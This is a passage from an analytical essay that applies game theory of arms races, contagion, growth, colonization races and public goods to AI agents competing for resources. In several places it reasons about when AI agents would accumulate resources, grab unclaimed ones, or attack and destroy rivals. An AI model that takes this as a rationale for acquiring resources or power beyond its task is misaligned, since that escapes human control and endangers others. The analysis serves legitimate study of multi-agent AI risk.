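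x = (1 − F(y))µ + F(y)d.

Since y is at least x, F(y) is at least F(x). Since d is larger than µ, replacing F(y) with F(x) cannot raise the right-hand side. So x is at least (1 − F(x))µ + F(x)d, which is more than F(x)d. But the multiplier condition requires x to be at most F(x)d, so the supposed equilibrium can't exist.

For the second part, suppose the condition fails at some cost c, so that c > F(c)d. If µ is small enough, an agent with cost c holds back even if it expects every agent with a lower cost to accumulate. An agent with the maximum cost would accumulate if it expected all the others to do so. Because F has no jumps, at some cost between these two an agent is indifferent when all agents with lower costs accumulate. If agents below that cost accumulate and agents above it hold back, no agent has a reason to change.

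When the condition holds, agents don't have to guess which equilibrium their rivals have in mind. They can rule out holding back by the agents for whom accumulating is least burdensome, then by those for whom it is slightly more so, and so on until only accumulation is left. The states in this model arm even though they understand the spiral perfectly, whereas Jervis had suggested that arms spirals happen partly because the actors don't understand them.

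### The agents in between

If dominant strategy types still make up 1.25% of the population but nearly all other agents have costs between 4 and 8, contagion stops at once because almost no agent has a cost just above 0.1. An agent with a cost of 4 accumulates only if it believes its rival has at least a 39% chance of accumulating, since (4 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1) is about 0.39. Dominant strategy types would therefore have to make up about 39% of the population to start contagion.

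The share of dominant strategy types is 1.25% in both examples, but in one everyone accumulates and in the other almost everyone can hold back. The outcome therefore depends on more than the number of maximizers. Accumulation spreads only if there is a chain of intermediate agents, some who accumulate at the slightest alarm and others who accumulate only after those have done so. If the chain has a gap, all the agents above it, who are harder to alarm, can hold back.

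Baliga and Sjöström remark that Kydd's model has no contagion in their sense, because it contains greedy states and security seekers but no types in between. Universal accumulation is an equilibrium in both models, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model contagion makes it the only one.

The multiplier condition holds when all costs are equally likely or when low costs are more common than high ones. It fails when low-cost agents are rare enough or when most agents have nearly the same cost. With d at 10, it fails if 95% of agents have costs between 5.5 and 6.5. Agents with costs just below 5.5 would accumulate only if they expected more than half of their rivals to do so, but at most 5% of agents have lower costs. Uncertainty about how much rivals' costs differ therefore drives contagion.

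Contagion can also stop partway if some agents never accumulate. The 2004 model excludes such agents by keeping every cost below d, and Baliga and Sjöström's *Causes of War* again assumes there are none who could stop the cascade. Suppose costs in the uniform example run from 0 to 16 instead of 0 to 8, with µ raised to 0.2 to keep the share of dominant strategy types at 1.25%. More than a third of agents then have costs above d and hold back even against a rival that is certain to accumulate. Contagion stops with 3.2% of agents accumulating, which is now the only equilibrium. Agents with firm scruples about accumulating at others' expense could therefore protect more agents than just their own rivals.

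### When one agent's cost is public

Contagion requires each agent to be unsure of the other's cost. If A knows B's cost, and B knows that A knows it, A has no reason to fear that B is a hidden dominant strategy type, and B has no reason to think that A fears this. B has to worry only that A may be a dominant strategy type. In the uniform example, if B's cost is above 0.22, which it is 97% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which B holds back and so does A, unless A is one of the 1.25% that are dominant strategy types. Both agents may still accumulate if each expects the other to, but this is no longer inevitable.

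### When agents have similar costs

The model assumes that agents' costs are independent. Baliga and Sjöström defend this by noting that much of what makes arming attractive or costly is particular to a country or its leader, such as the prestige of nuclear weapons or the other uses a leader sees for the money. *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information* also treats independence as natural when the uncertainty is about each side's innate attitude to hostility, but notes that the two sides' types may be linked if they are fighting over a resource such as oil. Two AI agents that buy computing power in the same market could have similar costs for the same reason, even if their goals were unrelated.

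*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies games in which both players observe the same uncertain payoffs with small errors. It shows that as the errors shrink, rational players end up in the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, which is roughly the safer one for players who are very unsure what the other will do. With the payoffs above, universal accumulation is risk-dominant if the two agents' costs total less than d + µ. In the example d + µ is 10.1, so two agents with costs of 4 each would accumulate, while two with costs of 6 each would hold back.

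With independent uniform costs, both pairs accumulate. Here, by contrast, an agent that observes a cost of 6 expects its rival's cost to be close to 6 too, so it gives little weight to the possibility that the rival's cost is very low. The share of dominant-strategy types in the population then matters much less than the cost of accumulating for the two agents that meet.

Correlation between agents' costs doesn't necessarily make restraint possible, though. Baliga and Sjöström cite Morris and Shin's *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games*, which shows that either enough uncertainty or enough correlation can leave only one equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström infer that their own result would still hold if something affected everyone's costs, as long as costs differed enough for other reasons. A common price of computing power might therefore make little difference if AI agents otherwise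 varied widely.

### When one agent's accumulation discourages another's

In the games so far, the more likely an agent thinks its rival is to accumulate, the more inclined it is to accumulate too. Economists call such choices *strategic complements*. If an agent is less inclined to accumulate when it expects its rival to, the choices are *strategic substitutes*. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* uses the game of chicken as its example of substitutes. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants to keep going only if the other will swerve.

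With the payoffs above, an agent that switches from restraint to accumulation gains d − c if its rival accumulates and µ − c if its rival holds back. The choices are therefore complements if d is larger than µ and substitutes if µ is larger than d. When they are substitutes, fear of a maximizer makes other agents hold back, so this kind of contagion can't start.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) examines when each case applies. In its game, two players share a territory and each can try to seize more of it. If only one does, the other must either concede or fight at a possible disadvantage. If both do, they fight on equal terms. For evenly matched players, the choices are complements when fighting does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. A larger first-mover advantage increases both what a player loses when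 only the other side tries to seize territory and what it gains when only it does. The loss matters more to players who value each additional piece of territory less than the last.

Baliga and Sjöström's game can be applied to bounded agents, though they don't discuss them. Suppose each agent holds half of the territory and needs exactly that half. It gains nothing from the other half, but fails entirely at its goal if it loses its own. The two agents' choices are then complements if moving first brings any advantage and fighting costs less than half the value of the goal. If two unbounded maximizers play the same game and their utility equals the territory they hold, their choices are substitutes whenever fighting costs anything. The spiral of fear is therefore more natural between bounded agents than between maximizers.

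### When the same agents meet repeatedly

An agent that will meet its rival again has another reason to hold back, because accumulating now may start a race later. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016) adds this reason to Baliga and Sjöström's game by having two states play it in every period. Each state holds back until one of them arms. From then on both arm in every period, except that a state with a cost above d never arms. The model assumes that costs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and that states value next period's payoffs at more than half of this period's.

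Balsgaard showed that such an equilibrium exists, and that even some dominant strategy types hold back at first in it. The table applies his formulas to a case where 10% of states are dominant strategy types (µ = 0.1) and states value next period's payoffs at 90% of this period's.

| Share that never arms | Share that arms in a single encounter | Share that arms first in repeated play |
|---|---|---|
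| 1% | 91% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 17% | 6.1% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 8.0% |

When hardly any states never arm, arming spreads to almost every state in a single encounter, but in repeated play nearly every state starts by holding back. States that never arm reduce fear, but in repeated play they also tempt aggressive states by making retaliation less likely. Balsgaard proves that the temptation outweighs the reduction in fear, and he therefore advises states not to renounce nuclear weapons unconditionally.

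He proposes that the model explains why only nine states had nuclear weapons in 2015, although forecasters in the 1960s had expected 15 to 25 by the end of the 1970s. He acknowledges that other scholars credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty or domestic politics. We can't tell from the number of nuclear states which explanation is right.

Balsgaard's result depends on a state surviving a period in which it was caught unarmed. The state loses d once, sees what its rival did, and arms from then on. An AI agent that lost everything in one encounter, including the means to retaliate, couldn't punish its rival afterwards, so the prospect of an arms race wouldn't deter the rival. Balsgaard also doesn't show that restraint is the only equilibrium in repeated play.

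### Would AI agents differ by degrees or fall into clusters?

Nobody has measured the costs of accumulation for AI agents, so we can only reason about how they might vary. Many of the factors that determine them vary by degrees, such as the price of electricity, the time left to finish a task and the effort an agent must divert from its main work. This would tend to fill in the gaps between agents' costs that stop contagion. But many agents may run on a handful of models, and agents built on the same model may share attitudes to risk and to taking resources, so their costs might form a few clusters with gaps between them.

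A single tight cluster, such as 95% of agents with costs near 6, would protect its members, but several clusters might not. In the next example, d is still 10, µ is still 0.1, and the population consists of the following groups.

| Share of population | Cost of accumulating | Accumulates if it expects at least this share to |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | below 0.1 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 11.1% |
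| 58% | 4 | 39.4% |

The 2% are enough to make the 10% group accumulate, which brings the total to 12%. That is enough for the 30% group, and the resulting 42% is enough for everyone else. But if the cost for the 10% group were 0.5 instead of 0.25, its members would not accumulate unless they expected at least 4% of agents to do so, and contagion could stop at 2%. A developer whose model ran that group could prevent the cascade by making its agents slightly more reluctant to accumulate, provided the other agents knew about the change.

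That proviso matters because agents respond to the distribution they believe in, even if it is wrong. Suppose every agent actually has a cost of 6 and none is a maximizer, but all of them believe, and know that the others believe, that costs are uniform from 0 to 8. Each agent then goes through the same 14 rounds of reasoning and accumulates.

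## How much must a bounded agent accumulate, and does it ever stop?

In the games so far, an agent either accumulates or holds back. In practice it also has to decide how much to accumulate, and the right amount depends on what its rivals hold and how hard it is to take resources by force. Suppose an attacker needs at least m times the defender's stock to win. A bounded agent is then safe if it holds more than 1/m of its strongest rival's stock, provided its rivals don't combine against it.

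In the earlier example with the stores, m was 1, so the agent needed 40 stores to match a rival with 400 units. If m is 3, it needs only 14, and building them uses up 0.065 of the goal's value instead of 0.195.

This requirement grows whenever the rival does, even though the agent's goal stays the same. The agent's limit was 200 stores, or 2,000 units. A rival that grows by 10% a period outgrows that defence after 17 periods when m is 1. When m is 3, the rival needs 6,000 units, which takes 29 periods. An agent that would have kept 30 units if accidents were the only risk could therefore end up holding 2,000, which would protect it only for a while.

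### Fearon's arming model

Two rivals can stop accumulating if they reach a level at which neither gains by going further. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, looked for that level in a model of two states, so applying his results to AI agents is an inference. In each period, both states receive the same income, and each decides whether to spend part of it on one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. Arms never wear out. An attacker with at least m times the defender's arms wins and gains extra income in every later period, while the defender gets nothing from then on. An attacker with fewer arms than that loses everything. Both states know each other's aims, so neither arms out of suspicion.

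Suppose m is 1.5 and both states start with nothing. If each has one unit, a state that builds another without a response has a two-to-one advantage and wins. If each has two, it has three against two, which is just enough to win. If each has three, it has only four against three and loses, so both states can stop there. In general, states with a units each can stop when a + 1 < ma, or equivalently when a > 1/(m − 1). Both build up to the smallest whole number above that value.

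| m | 1/(m − 1) | Units at which each state stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 101 |

If m is exactly 1, there is no stopping point. Both states build in every period for ever, although they never fight.

A unit in this model is the amount a state can build before its rival notices and responds, so the stopping point also depends on how well rivals can watch each other. If m is 1.5 and each agent can add 100 servers unnoticed, two agents would stop at 300 servers each. If they checked on each other four times as often, and each could therefore add only 25 unnoticed, they would stop at 75 each.

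The states race only if conquest is worth more than the cost of a unit of arms. Two states that place no value on conquest never arm in this model, because each knows that the other doesn't value it either. The states must also prefer paying for the race to its alternatives. In a second version of the model, where arms change the probability of winning, Fearon gives an example in which each state would have to build six units before they could stop. Two states that start with no arms would rather fight immediately, at even odds, than pay for six units each.

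Agreements can't hold below the stopping point either, because a state whose rival cheats may not survive to retaliate. They could still help states reduce their arms when the stopping point falls. If a change in technology lowered it from four units to three, a state that cut its arms alone might be attacked because it had three units and its rival still had four, so both would have to make the cut together.

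### A security seeker against a greedy state

So far both states have wanted to conquer each other. Fearon also pairs a greedy state with a security seeker, which arms only to deter an attack. Each state again knows what the other wants. If the security seeker is certain to arm, the greedy state has no use for an army, since it could never win anything with it. If the greedy state therefore never arms, the security seeker can save its money by not arming. But then the greedy state should arm and attack. No pair of predictable plans is stable, so in equilibrium each state arms with some probability. These probabilities can represent each side's uncertainty about the private preferences of the other side's leaders, so the leaders need not be choosing at random.

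The security seeker arms more on average. In one of Fearon's examples, a unit costs half of a period's income and the greedy state values its rival's territory 80% as much as its own. There is a 98.6% chance that the security seeker builds one unit, the greedy state builds none, and the race ends in peace. Someone who judged the two states by their weapons would therefore usually mistake the security seeker for the aggressor. The probability of war is about 0.2% in this example and below 1.6% in all five of his examples.

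War becomes more likely if both states arm. In the highest-risk example, the probability of war is about 1.5% overall but 46% once each state has built a unit. A security seeker that already has some arms would suffer less in a war, so it is more willing to gamble that it has enough.

When states don't know each other's aims, suspicion can also affect how much they build. Fearon considers two states that each have one unit of arms, in a setting where two greedy states would stop at two each. A greedy state always builds the second unit, but a security seeker builds it only if it puts the chance that the other state is greedy above a threshold. That threshold is about 8% if a unit costs half of a period's income, next period's income counts for 90% as much as this period's, and a two-to-one advantage in arms wins two wars out of three. Above the threshold, even two security seekers build the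 second unit and then stop, as two greedy states would.

### Why a maximizer doesn't stop where a greedy state does

The greedy state in Fearon's model wants territory, and weapons are only an expense to it, so it has no reason to build more once conquest is out of reach. An unbounded maximizer wants the resources themselves. A strong defence can deter it from attacking, but not from growing by building, trading and claiming what nobody owns, and what it gathers may later help it to attack.

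A bounded agent that faces a maximizer has no safe stopping point. If m is 1.5, two greedy states with three units each would stop accumulating. A maximizer would continue to four units and then to five, at which point three units would no longer protect the bounded agent. To stay safe, the bounded agent must hold more than two thirds of what the maximizer holds, however much that becomes.

In a footnote, Fearon mentions a closer counterpart to a maximizer. Some greedy states may keep large armies for domestic political reasons, whether or not they can conquer anyone. But an army uses up income, while a maximizer's holdings can produce more resources.

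The 1/m rule also assumes that a maximizer can use all its resources in an attack. If it could use only a tenth of them, a bounded agent that could devote all its own resources to defence would need only a tenth of what the rule requires. But that amount would still grow at the same rate as the maximizer's resources.

### Growth and the case for acting early

A maximizer that starts small can therefore become a threat without attacking anyone. Suppose it holds 1% of all resources and grows by 10% a period, while everyone else together holds 99% and grows by 5%. The others start with 99 times as much, and the ratio between the two growth factors is 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. The maximizer draws level after t periods, where

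1.048^t = 99,

which gives a t of about 99. The next table varies the starting share and the growth rate, with everyone else still growing by 5%. The last column shows when the maximizer could defeat all the others together if m is 3.

| Maximizer's starting share | Maximizer's growth per period | Periods until it equals everyone else | Periods until it has three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
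| 1% | 10% | 99 | 122 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 148 | 172 |
| 1% | 6% | 485 | 601 |

Starting with a tenth of the resources delays the maximizer by only about 50 periods. Reducing its growth rate from 10% to 6% delays it by almost 400. So over long periods, a small advantage in growth rate matters more than a small starting share.

Bounded agents might grow more slowly than maximizers because they spend resources on their goals or stop gathering once they have enough. But unless its goal has a deadline, a bounded agent could keep pace by putting everything into growth first and pursuing the goal later. Until it turned to its goal, it would behave exactly like a maximizer.

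In the first row of the table, if everyone else also grew by 10% from the start, the maximizer would stay at 1% forever. If they waited 50 periods before matching its growth, it would stay at about 9%, or about 40% if they waited 90. This is a reason to respond early, but waiting also has advantages. The others may learn whether the suspect really is a maximizer, and growing faster than necessary has drawbacks and may frighten everyone else. With m at 3 there seems to be plenty of time, since the others are safe together until the maximizer has three quarters of everything.

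A bounded agent on its own has much less time to respond. If it starts with 1% of resources, as the maximizer does, and grows by 5% per period, the maximizer will have three times as much as the agent after 24 periods. The agent has to respond before then unless it can pool its defence with others.

The most drastic early response would be to destroy a suspected maximizer while it is small. Agents with 99% of the resources could easily do this together, but they would be acting when they knew least about the suspect's goals. If they were willing to destroy small agents on suspicion, every small agent that others might suspect, even one with modest goals, would have a new reason to accumulate resources.

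### The cost of deterrence

Even when two rivals reach a stopping point, they usually have to pay to stay there. This cost is central to Fearon's 2018 article, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*. In its model, states arm to deter attack, to take territory, and to influence how they settle other disputes. Spending on deterrence makes peace less valuable to a state and war more attractive by comparison, which forces its rival to spend more on deterrence. The two states can agree to limit this competition only as long as neither comes to prefer war. All this happens even when both states know each other's aims.

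Fearon's 2011 paper contains a simpler version in which each unit of arms has an upkeep cost. The following example applies his condition for a stable level of arms. Each state values the other's territory at 80% of its own, a new unit costs half of one period's income, and next period's income counts for 90% of this period's. A state's probability of winning a war is its share of the two states' combined arms. Without upkeep, the states can stop at three units each. If each unit costs 1% of income per period to maintain, they need four. If upkeep is 2%, no level is stable. At low levels, a state could gain by building once and attacking, and at high levels, upkeep makes peace so expensive that a state would rather risk a war.

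Upkeep can even give a bounded agent a reason to attack, because defeating its only rival would let it stop spending resources on defence. If permanent defence would take away a fifth of the value the agent gets from its goal, and fighting itself would take away nothing, the agent does better to attack whenever its chance of winning is above 80%. This result follows from the comparison in Fearon's papers between the value of peace and the value of war, though neither paper discusses AI agents. A long period of deterrence that uses many resources can therefore make bounded agents dangerous to one another, even if each knows that the other wants nothing more than it already has.

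In a correction to his 2018 article, Fearon wrote that when one state in the model comes to value territory more, the other's level of arms "tends to increase", provided that arms also affect other disputes and both states arm at the same time. He noted a parallel with the political scientist David Lake's description of democracies as "powerful pacifists", which have strong armed forces but little interest in taking territory. A bounded agent beside a maximizer might end up in a similar position.

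### The race for unclaimed resources

A bounded agent may not care who takes unowned resources, but whoever takes them becomes stronger, which under the 1/m rule can increase the amount everyone else needs.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models such a race among civilizations that spread from star to star. Colonists settle at an "oasis", such as a star system, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson assumes nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. He also assumes that colonists differ in what they want, choose their strategies independently and have been expanding for a very long time.

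Under these assumptions, selection determines how colonists at the frontier behave. If each frontier colony could send out enough seeds for two to survive and found new colonies, some colonists could accept fewer surviving seeds in return for moving faster, for example by launching sooner. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until there is no growth left to trade for speed, and on average only one seed from each colony survives to settle a new oasis. If one seed in a million survives the journey, each colony uses enormous resources to launch a million seeds just to replace itself.

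Hanson's model ignores differences in how hard it is to defend an oasis and assumes that the first colonists to land on one keep it. Colonists who prefer to stay at home don't lose what they have, so the argument doesn't depend on fear. But they soon have no descendants at the frontier, which comes to consist of fast expanders even if those were rare at the start.

Hanson finds that the colonists would pass over oases where growth was too slow, and that very few would remain far behind the frontier. Large regions could therefore stay quiet and full of unused resources. A bounded agent living in one would be safe as long as nobody came back for what the first wave had left.

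In an email discussion of the paper, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argued that regions would still have reason to fear falling too far behind their neighbours, and that this fear would push them towards maximum speed. Wei Dai asked whether the pressure would apply only at the borders, so that the interior of each region might remain almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long but said that someone would have to work out a model to see.

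Other work questions whether selection would have enough generations to produce this result. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, so competition acts over many generations. Settlers who travelled much further at each step would go through few generations and might adopt different strategies. The essay *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If so, much could depend on who launches first, and selection over many generations would matter less.

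Agents with other goals could also expand as fast as possible and turn to those goals only when there was nothing left to claim. A few extra instructions about what to do at the end would add almost nothing to the weight of a probe that carries instructions for building a settlement. A bounded agent could use the same strategy if it feared what a maximizer would do with an empty galaxy, though it would then take far more than its goal requires. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of strategies among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. If they coordinate well, they could divide the resources in advance and avoid using up most of them in the race.

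### What could end the process

A stronger defence reduces what a bounded agent needs, but if m stays fixed, this only delays the problem. In the growth example, raising m from 3 to 30 would give the others about 50 more periods. For accumulation to stop, the resources needed for defence would have to grow much more slowly than the attacker's. Encryption comes close to this, because each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of guesses an attacker may need. Ten extra bits are enough to offset a thousandfold increase in the attacker's computing power. An agent whose only goal was to keep some information secret could therefore stop accumulating early. But encryption doesn't protect the machines an agent runs on or their supply of electricity.

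Physical limits eventually stop all growth. At 10% a period, resources would multiply by about 500 billion billion in 500 periods, so no agent could sustain that rate for long on one planet. Growth into space is also limited, because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe puts most distant galaxies permanently out of reach. These limits help a bounded agent only if they stop the maximizer before it has m times as much as the agent.

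Accumulation could also stop once every useful resource has an owner. A maximizer can then grow only by taking resources from others, which makes it much more like Fearon's greedy state. If its rivals are strong enough to rule out conquest, it can't grow further, and they can stop accumulating too. But agents that expect the final division to last have a strong reason to claim as much as they can beforehand, so competition may be most intense just before accumulation stops.

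There may also be too few resources left to protect every bounded agent. Suppose that at saturation a maximizer holds 40% of all resources and m is 3. Each bounded agent then needs just over 13.3% to be safe on its own. Unless bounded agents can defend themselves together, the remaining 60% is enough to protect only four of them, however little their goals require.

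## Does one maximizer matter more when there are many agents?

Nearly all the models so far have two players, but thousands of AI agents may share the same markets and networks. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer that has paid to train one system can run millions of instances of it. A bounded agent among many others has to consider every rival that could harm it. Even if it thinks each one is unlikely to be a maximizer, it can be nearly certain that at least one is.

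### Small doubts add up

Suppose there are n agents, and each rival is a maximizer with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of an agent's n − 1 rivals is a maximizer is

1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1).

If any one maximizer can threaten everyone and µ is zero, a bounded agent accumulates when the chance that at least one rival is a maximizer is above c/d. The threshold for the chance that any given rival is a maximizer is then roughly c/d divided by the number of rivals.

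| Agents | Chance of at least one maximizer if p = 1% | Threshold per rival if c/d = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 0.57% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.01% |

With a single rival, a bounded agent holds back if it is 96% sure that the rival is also bounded. Among 100 agents, it still accumulates when it is 99.9% sure of each rival.

The calculation assumes that one stock of defences works against all rivals. If the agent needed a separate defence against each, it would make a separate decision about each, and the threshold would stay at 5%. The calculation also assumes that whether one rival is a maximizer is independent of whether the others are. If all the rivals ran on the same model and shared its goals, the chance of at least one maximizer would be 1% however many there were.

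### How many agents can one maximizer reach?

A maximizer may be able to attack only a few of the other agents. Suppose again that 1% of agents are maximizers, and that each attacks a fixed number of victims chosen at random. The table gives the chance that a particular agent is attacked.

| Victims per maximizer | Chance of attack among 100 agents | Chance of attack among 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
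| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Everyone else | 63% | 99.3% |

In the first row, a larger population contains more maximizers but also more potential victims, and the two effects cancel out. For example, when agents meet in random pairs, only the average share of maximizers matters. Agents with a 5% threshold can therefore hold back in a population of a million that contains 10,000 maximizers, since that is a share of 1%.

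The row that fits AI agents depends on how they would take resources from one another. An attacker that finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it against every agent that runs that software, but an attacker that has to occupy data centres by force can probably take only a few at a time.

How often an agent can revise its decision also matters. An agent that can build defences just before each meeting compares a 1% risk with its 5% threshold and doesn't build them. If it has to decide once for the next hundred meetings, it faces a 63% chance of meeting at least one maximizer, the same risk as if all hundred rivals could reach it at once.

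An agent that threatens one neighbour can also come to threaten everyone, because it may use what it wins in one fight to wage the next. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, model a world of many small kingdoms that fight constantly. The eventual winner grows slowly and uncertainly at first, and then faster. Its growth depends on the technology of war, the kingdoms' resources and which kingdoms border each other. A bounded agent might therefore watch for a maximizer that is absorbing agents further away, even if none of its own neighbours is a maximizer.

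### Learning from the rivals one meets

Agents seldom know the true share of maximizers, and may estimate it from experience. In *War or peace?* (2006), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf studies a population of this kind. "Moderates" most want mutual cooperation, while "dominators" most want to exploit others' cooperation. Individuals don't need to know what the others know, and they adjust their behaviour as they learn from repeated interactions. Depending on where they start, they settle into peace or war. They can settle into war even if only a small percentage are dominators, because the moderates gradually come to imitate the dominators. Vanderschraaf concludes that war is inevitable in most realistic circumstances without a government.

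A much simpler learning rule than his can produce the same slide. Suppose 1% of agents are maximizers, everyone meets ten random rivals per round, and a bounded agent accumulates in the next round if at least one of those ten did. After the first round, 9.6% of the bounded agents have met a maximizer and start to accumulate. Because more rivals now accumulate, 67% of the bounded agents meet at least one who does in the second round. After the third round, nearly everyone accumulates.

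These agents overreact to small samples. If each met 100 rivals per round and accumulated only after seeing more than five do so, fewer than one in a thousand would start accumulating, and restraint would persist. So we can't conclude that war is inevitable among agents that keep long records or share them, which software could do more easily than people in Hobbes's state of nature.

### When a minority counts for more than its numbers

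Economists have studied a similar question about people who differ in how well they foresee what others will do. Haltiwanger and Waldman analysed such mixed populations in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985). In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), they found that "naive" agents, rather than "sophisticated" ones, have a disproportionate effect on the economy when choices are strategic complements, as they are in the contagion model.

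An unbounded maximizer may be very sophisticated, but like the naive agents, it doesn't adjust much to the others, while they adjust to it. In a hypothetical population, every agent would normally hold 50 units, but 10% hold 100 regardless of what the others do. If the rest kept holding 50, the average would rise to 55. If each of the rest instead adds 0.8 units for every unit by which the average rises, the average reaches about 68. If each cuts its holdings by 0.8 units for every unit of that rise, as might happen when choices are substitutes, the average reaches only about 53. The same minority therefore raises the average about six times as much when the others add units as when they cut them.

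Camerer and Fehr argue more generally in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that a selfish minority can produce an uncooperative result for everyone if its behaviour gives the majority a reason to copy it. A minority that cares about others can produce a cooperative result in the same way. In the example with 50 and 100 units, doubling the population changes nothing, because the effect depends on the minority's share. One maximizer among 1,000 agents would barely move the average. It would matter as much as the calculation at the start of this section implies only if it were a danger to agents individually.

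### Pooled defence

When there are more agents, each one also has more possible allies. In the earlier stores example, an agent alone needed 40 stores to match a rival with 400 units. Ten agents that defend one another need only four stores each, one more than each would keep anyway in case of accidents. Fourteen agents with three stores each already hold 420 units in total, so none of them needs to build more.

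Pooling also removes the shortage described earlier, in which a maximizer held 40% of all resources and needed three times a defender's stock to win. The remaining 60% could protect only four bounded agents if each defended itself separately. If the bounded agents pool that 60%, they have four and a half times what they need to protect the whole group, however many members it has.

If all agents start with equal holdings and 1% are maximizers, the maximizers together hold 1% of the resources, whether there are 100 agents or a million. If all the other agents pool their resources, they are about 99 times as strong. A bounded agent that can count on this pool needs to worry about the maximizers' total strength rather than whether at least one exists.

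An agent can count on a defensive pool only if the members can recognize an attack, move resources to the victim in time and trust one another with them. A hidden maximizer could join the pool and turn on the other members. Alliances may also be unstable even without hidden goals. In the standard theory of bargaining between two states, if the states know each other's strength and can keep their promises, there is always some agreement that both prefer to war. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows that with three players, war can be an equilibrium even when both conditions hold.

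Bounded agents could face a related problem if resources are scarce. Suppose three of them share 100 units equally and each needs 40. Any two can meet their goals by taking about 13 units from the third. But the third can offer either of them 40 units to change sides, and that agent would lose nothing by accepting, so neither partner can rely on the other. If each needed only 30 units, no pair would gain anything by taking from the third. Pooled defence is therefore more reliable among agents whose goals can all be met at once.

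### Free riders

Even agents that trust one another may leave the work of defence to others. A *public good* benefits everyone in a group, including members who contributed nothing to it. Pooled defence is a public good if the pool protects all bounded agents alike.

Suppose 100 agents don't know how strong their pool has to be, and each extra store raises every member's chance of keeping its goal by 0.001. The builder still gives up 0.005 per store, five times what it gets back, so no agent gains by building one. Yet each store is worth 0.1 to the group, twenty times what its builder gives up. The agents may end up with too little common defence and, if they foresee this, may fall back on large private stocks.

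Agents are less tempted to withhold their contributions when everyone knows exactly how much is enough. If ten agents know that the pool will fail unless each of them adds one more store, each would rather build its store than lose its goal. Uncertainty about the size of the threat makes agents fear their rivals, and it also makes each agent doubt that its own contribution will affect the outcome.

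In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) calculated how many free riders are enough to end contributions when some people care about fairness. In their game, each dollar a player contributes returns *a* dollars to each of the *n* players. Since *a* is less than 1 but *na* is more than 1, contributing costs the player money but benefits the group. A player who cares about fairness also feels a loss of α for each dollar by which the others are ahead on average, and β for each dollar by which the others are behind.

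A player never contributes if a + β is below 1, because a dollar contributed brings back a in money and at most β in relief at no longer being better off than others. Let k be the number of such players. Fehr and Schmidt prove that nobody at all contributes if

k/(n − 1) > a/2.

The willing players stop contributing because they strongly dislike earning so much less than the free riders. With four players and a at 0.5, one free rider is enough to make them stop, since 1/3 is more than 1/4. Fehr and Schmidt assume, based on a different experimental game, that 40% of people are willing to contribute at this value of a. Only 2.56% of random groups of four would then have no free rider.

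In larger groups, one free rider no longer has this power. Among 100 players with the same value of a, 25 free riders are enough to end contributions whatever the others are like. Fewer are enough if the willing players strongly resent earning less than others. If the willing players all have α = 1 and β = 0.6, two of the values Fehr and Schmidt assume, seven free riders are enough. The outcome again depends on the share of uncooperative players. A lone maximizer in a pool of 100 would be unlikely to destroy the pool by refusing to contribute, though it might by attacking.

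### Punishers

Fehr and Schmidt then let players pay to reduce one another's income after seeing who contributed. A selfish player would never do this, but a player who resents earning less than a free rider may pay to narrow the gap. If the others know this, they no longer gain by free riding, and everyone may contribute in full. One player willing to punish can be enough, even if all the others are completely selfish.

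For this to work, the punisher must also be willing to contribute when the others do, and each dollar of punishment must cost it less than

α/((n − 1)(1 + α)).

For a player with α = 4, the most resentful type that Fehr and Schmidt assume, this is about 27 cents in a group of four but only 0.8 cents in a group of 100. A punisher in the larger group compares itself with 99 others, so one cheat makes little difference to how far behind it feels. But a large group is more likely to contain such a player. If one person in ten has α = 4, a group of four includes at least one 34% of the time, and a group of 100 almost always does. Fehr and Schmidt therefore call the effect of group size ambiguous. They also acknowledge that nobody contributing is still an equilibrium, though they expect players to settle on full contributions, which is the best result for the group and treats everyone equally.

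A larger group is more likely to include at least one punisher as well as at least one maximizer, so size can help cooperation as well as harm it. But bounded agents seem unlikely to do the punishing. A bounded agent feels no resentment, so it would rather leave punishing free riders to others, as it would any other contribution. Developers might have to build a willingness to punish into some agents or assign the task to an outsider.

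### Enforcers and caps

An outside enforcer, such as a government or a platform operator, can change all three quantities in the threshold. It reduces d if it stops thefts or compensates the victims. It raises c if it fines agents for accumulating. It reduces µ if it prevents agents from using superior holdings against others.

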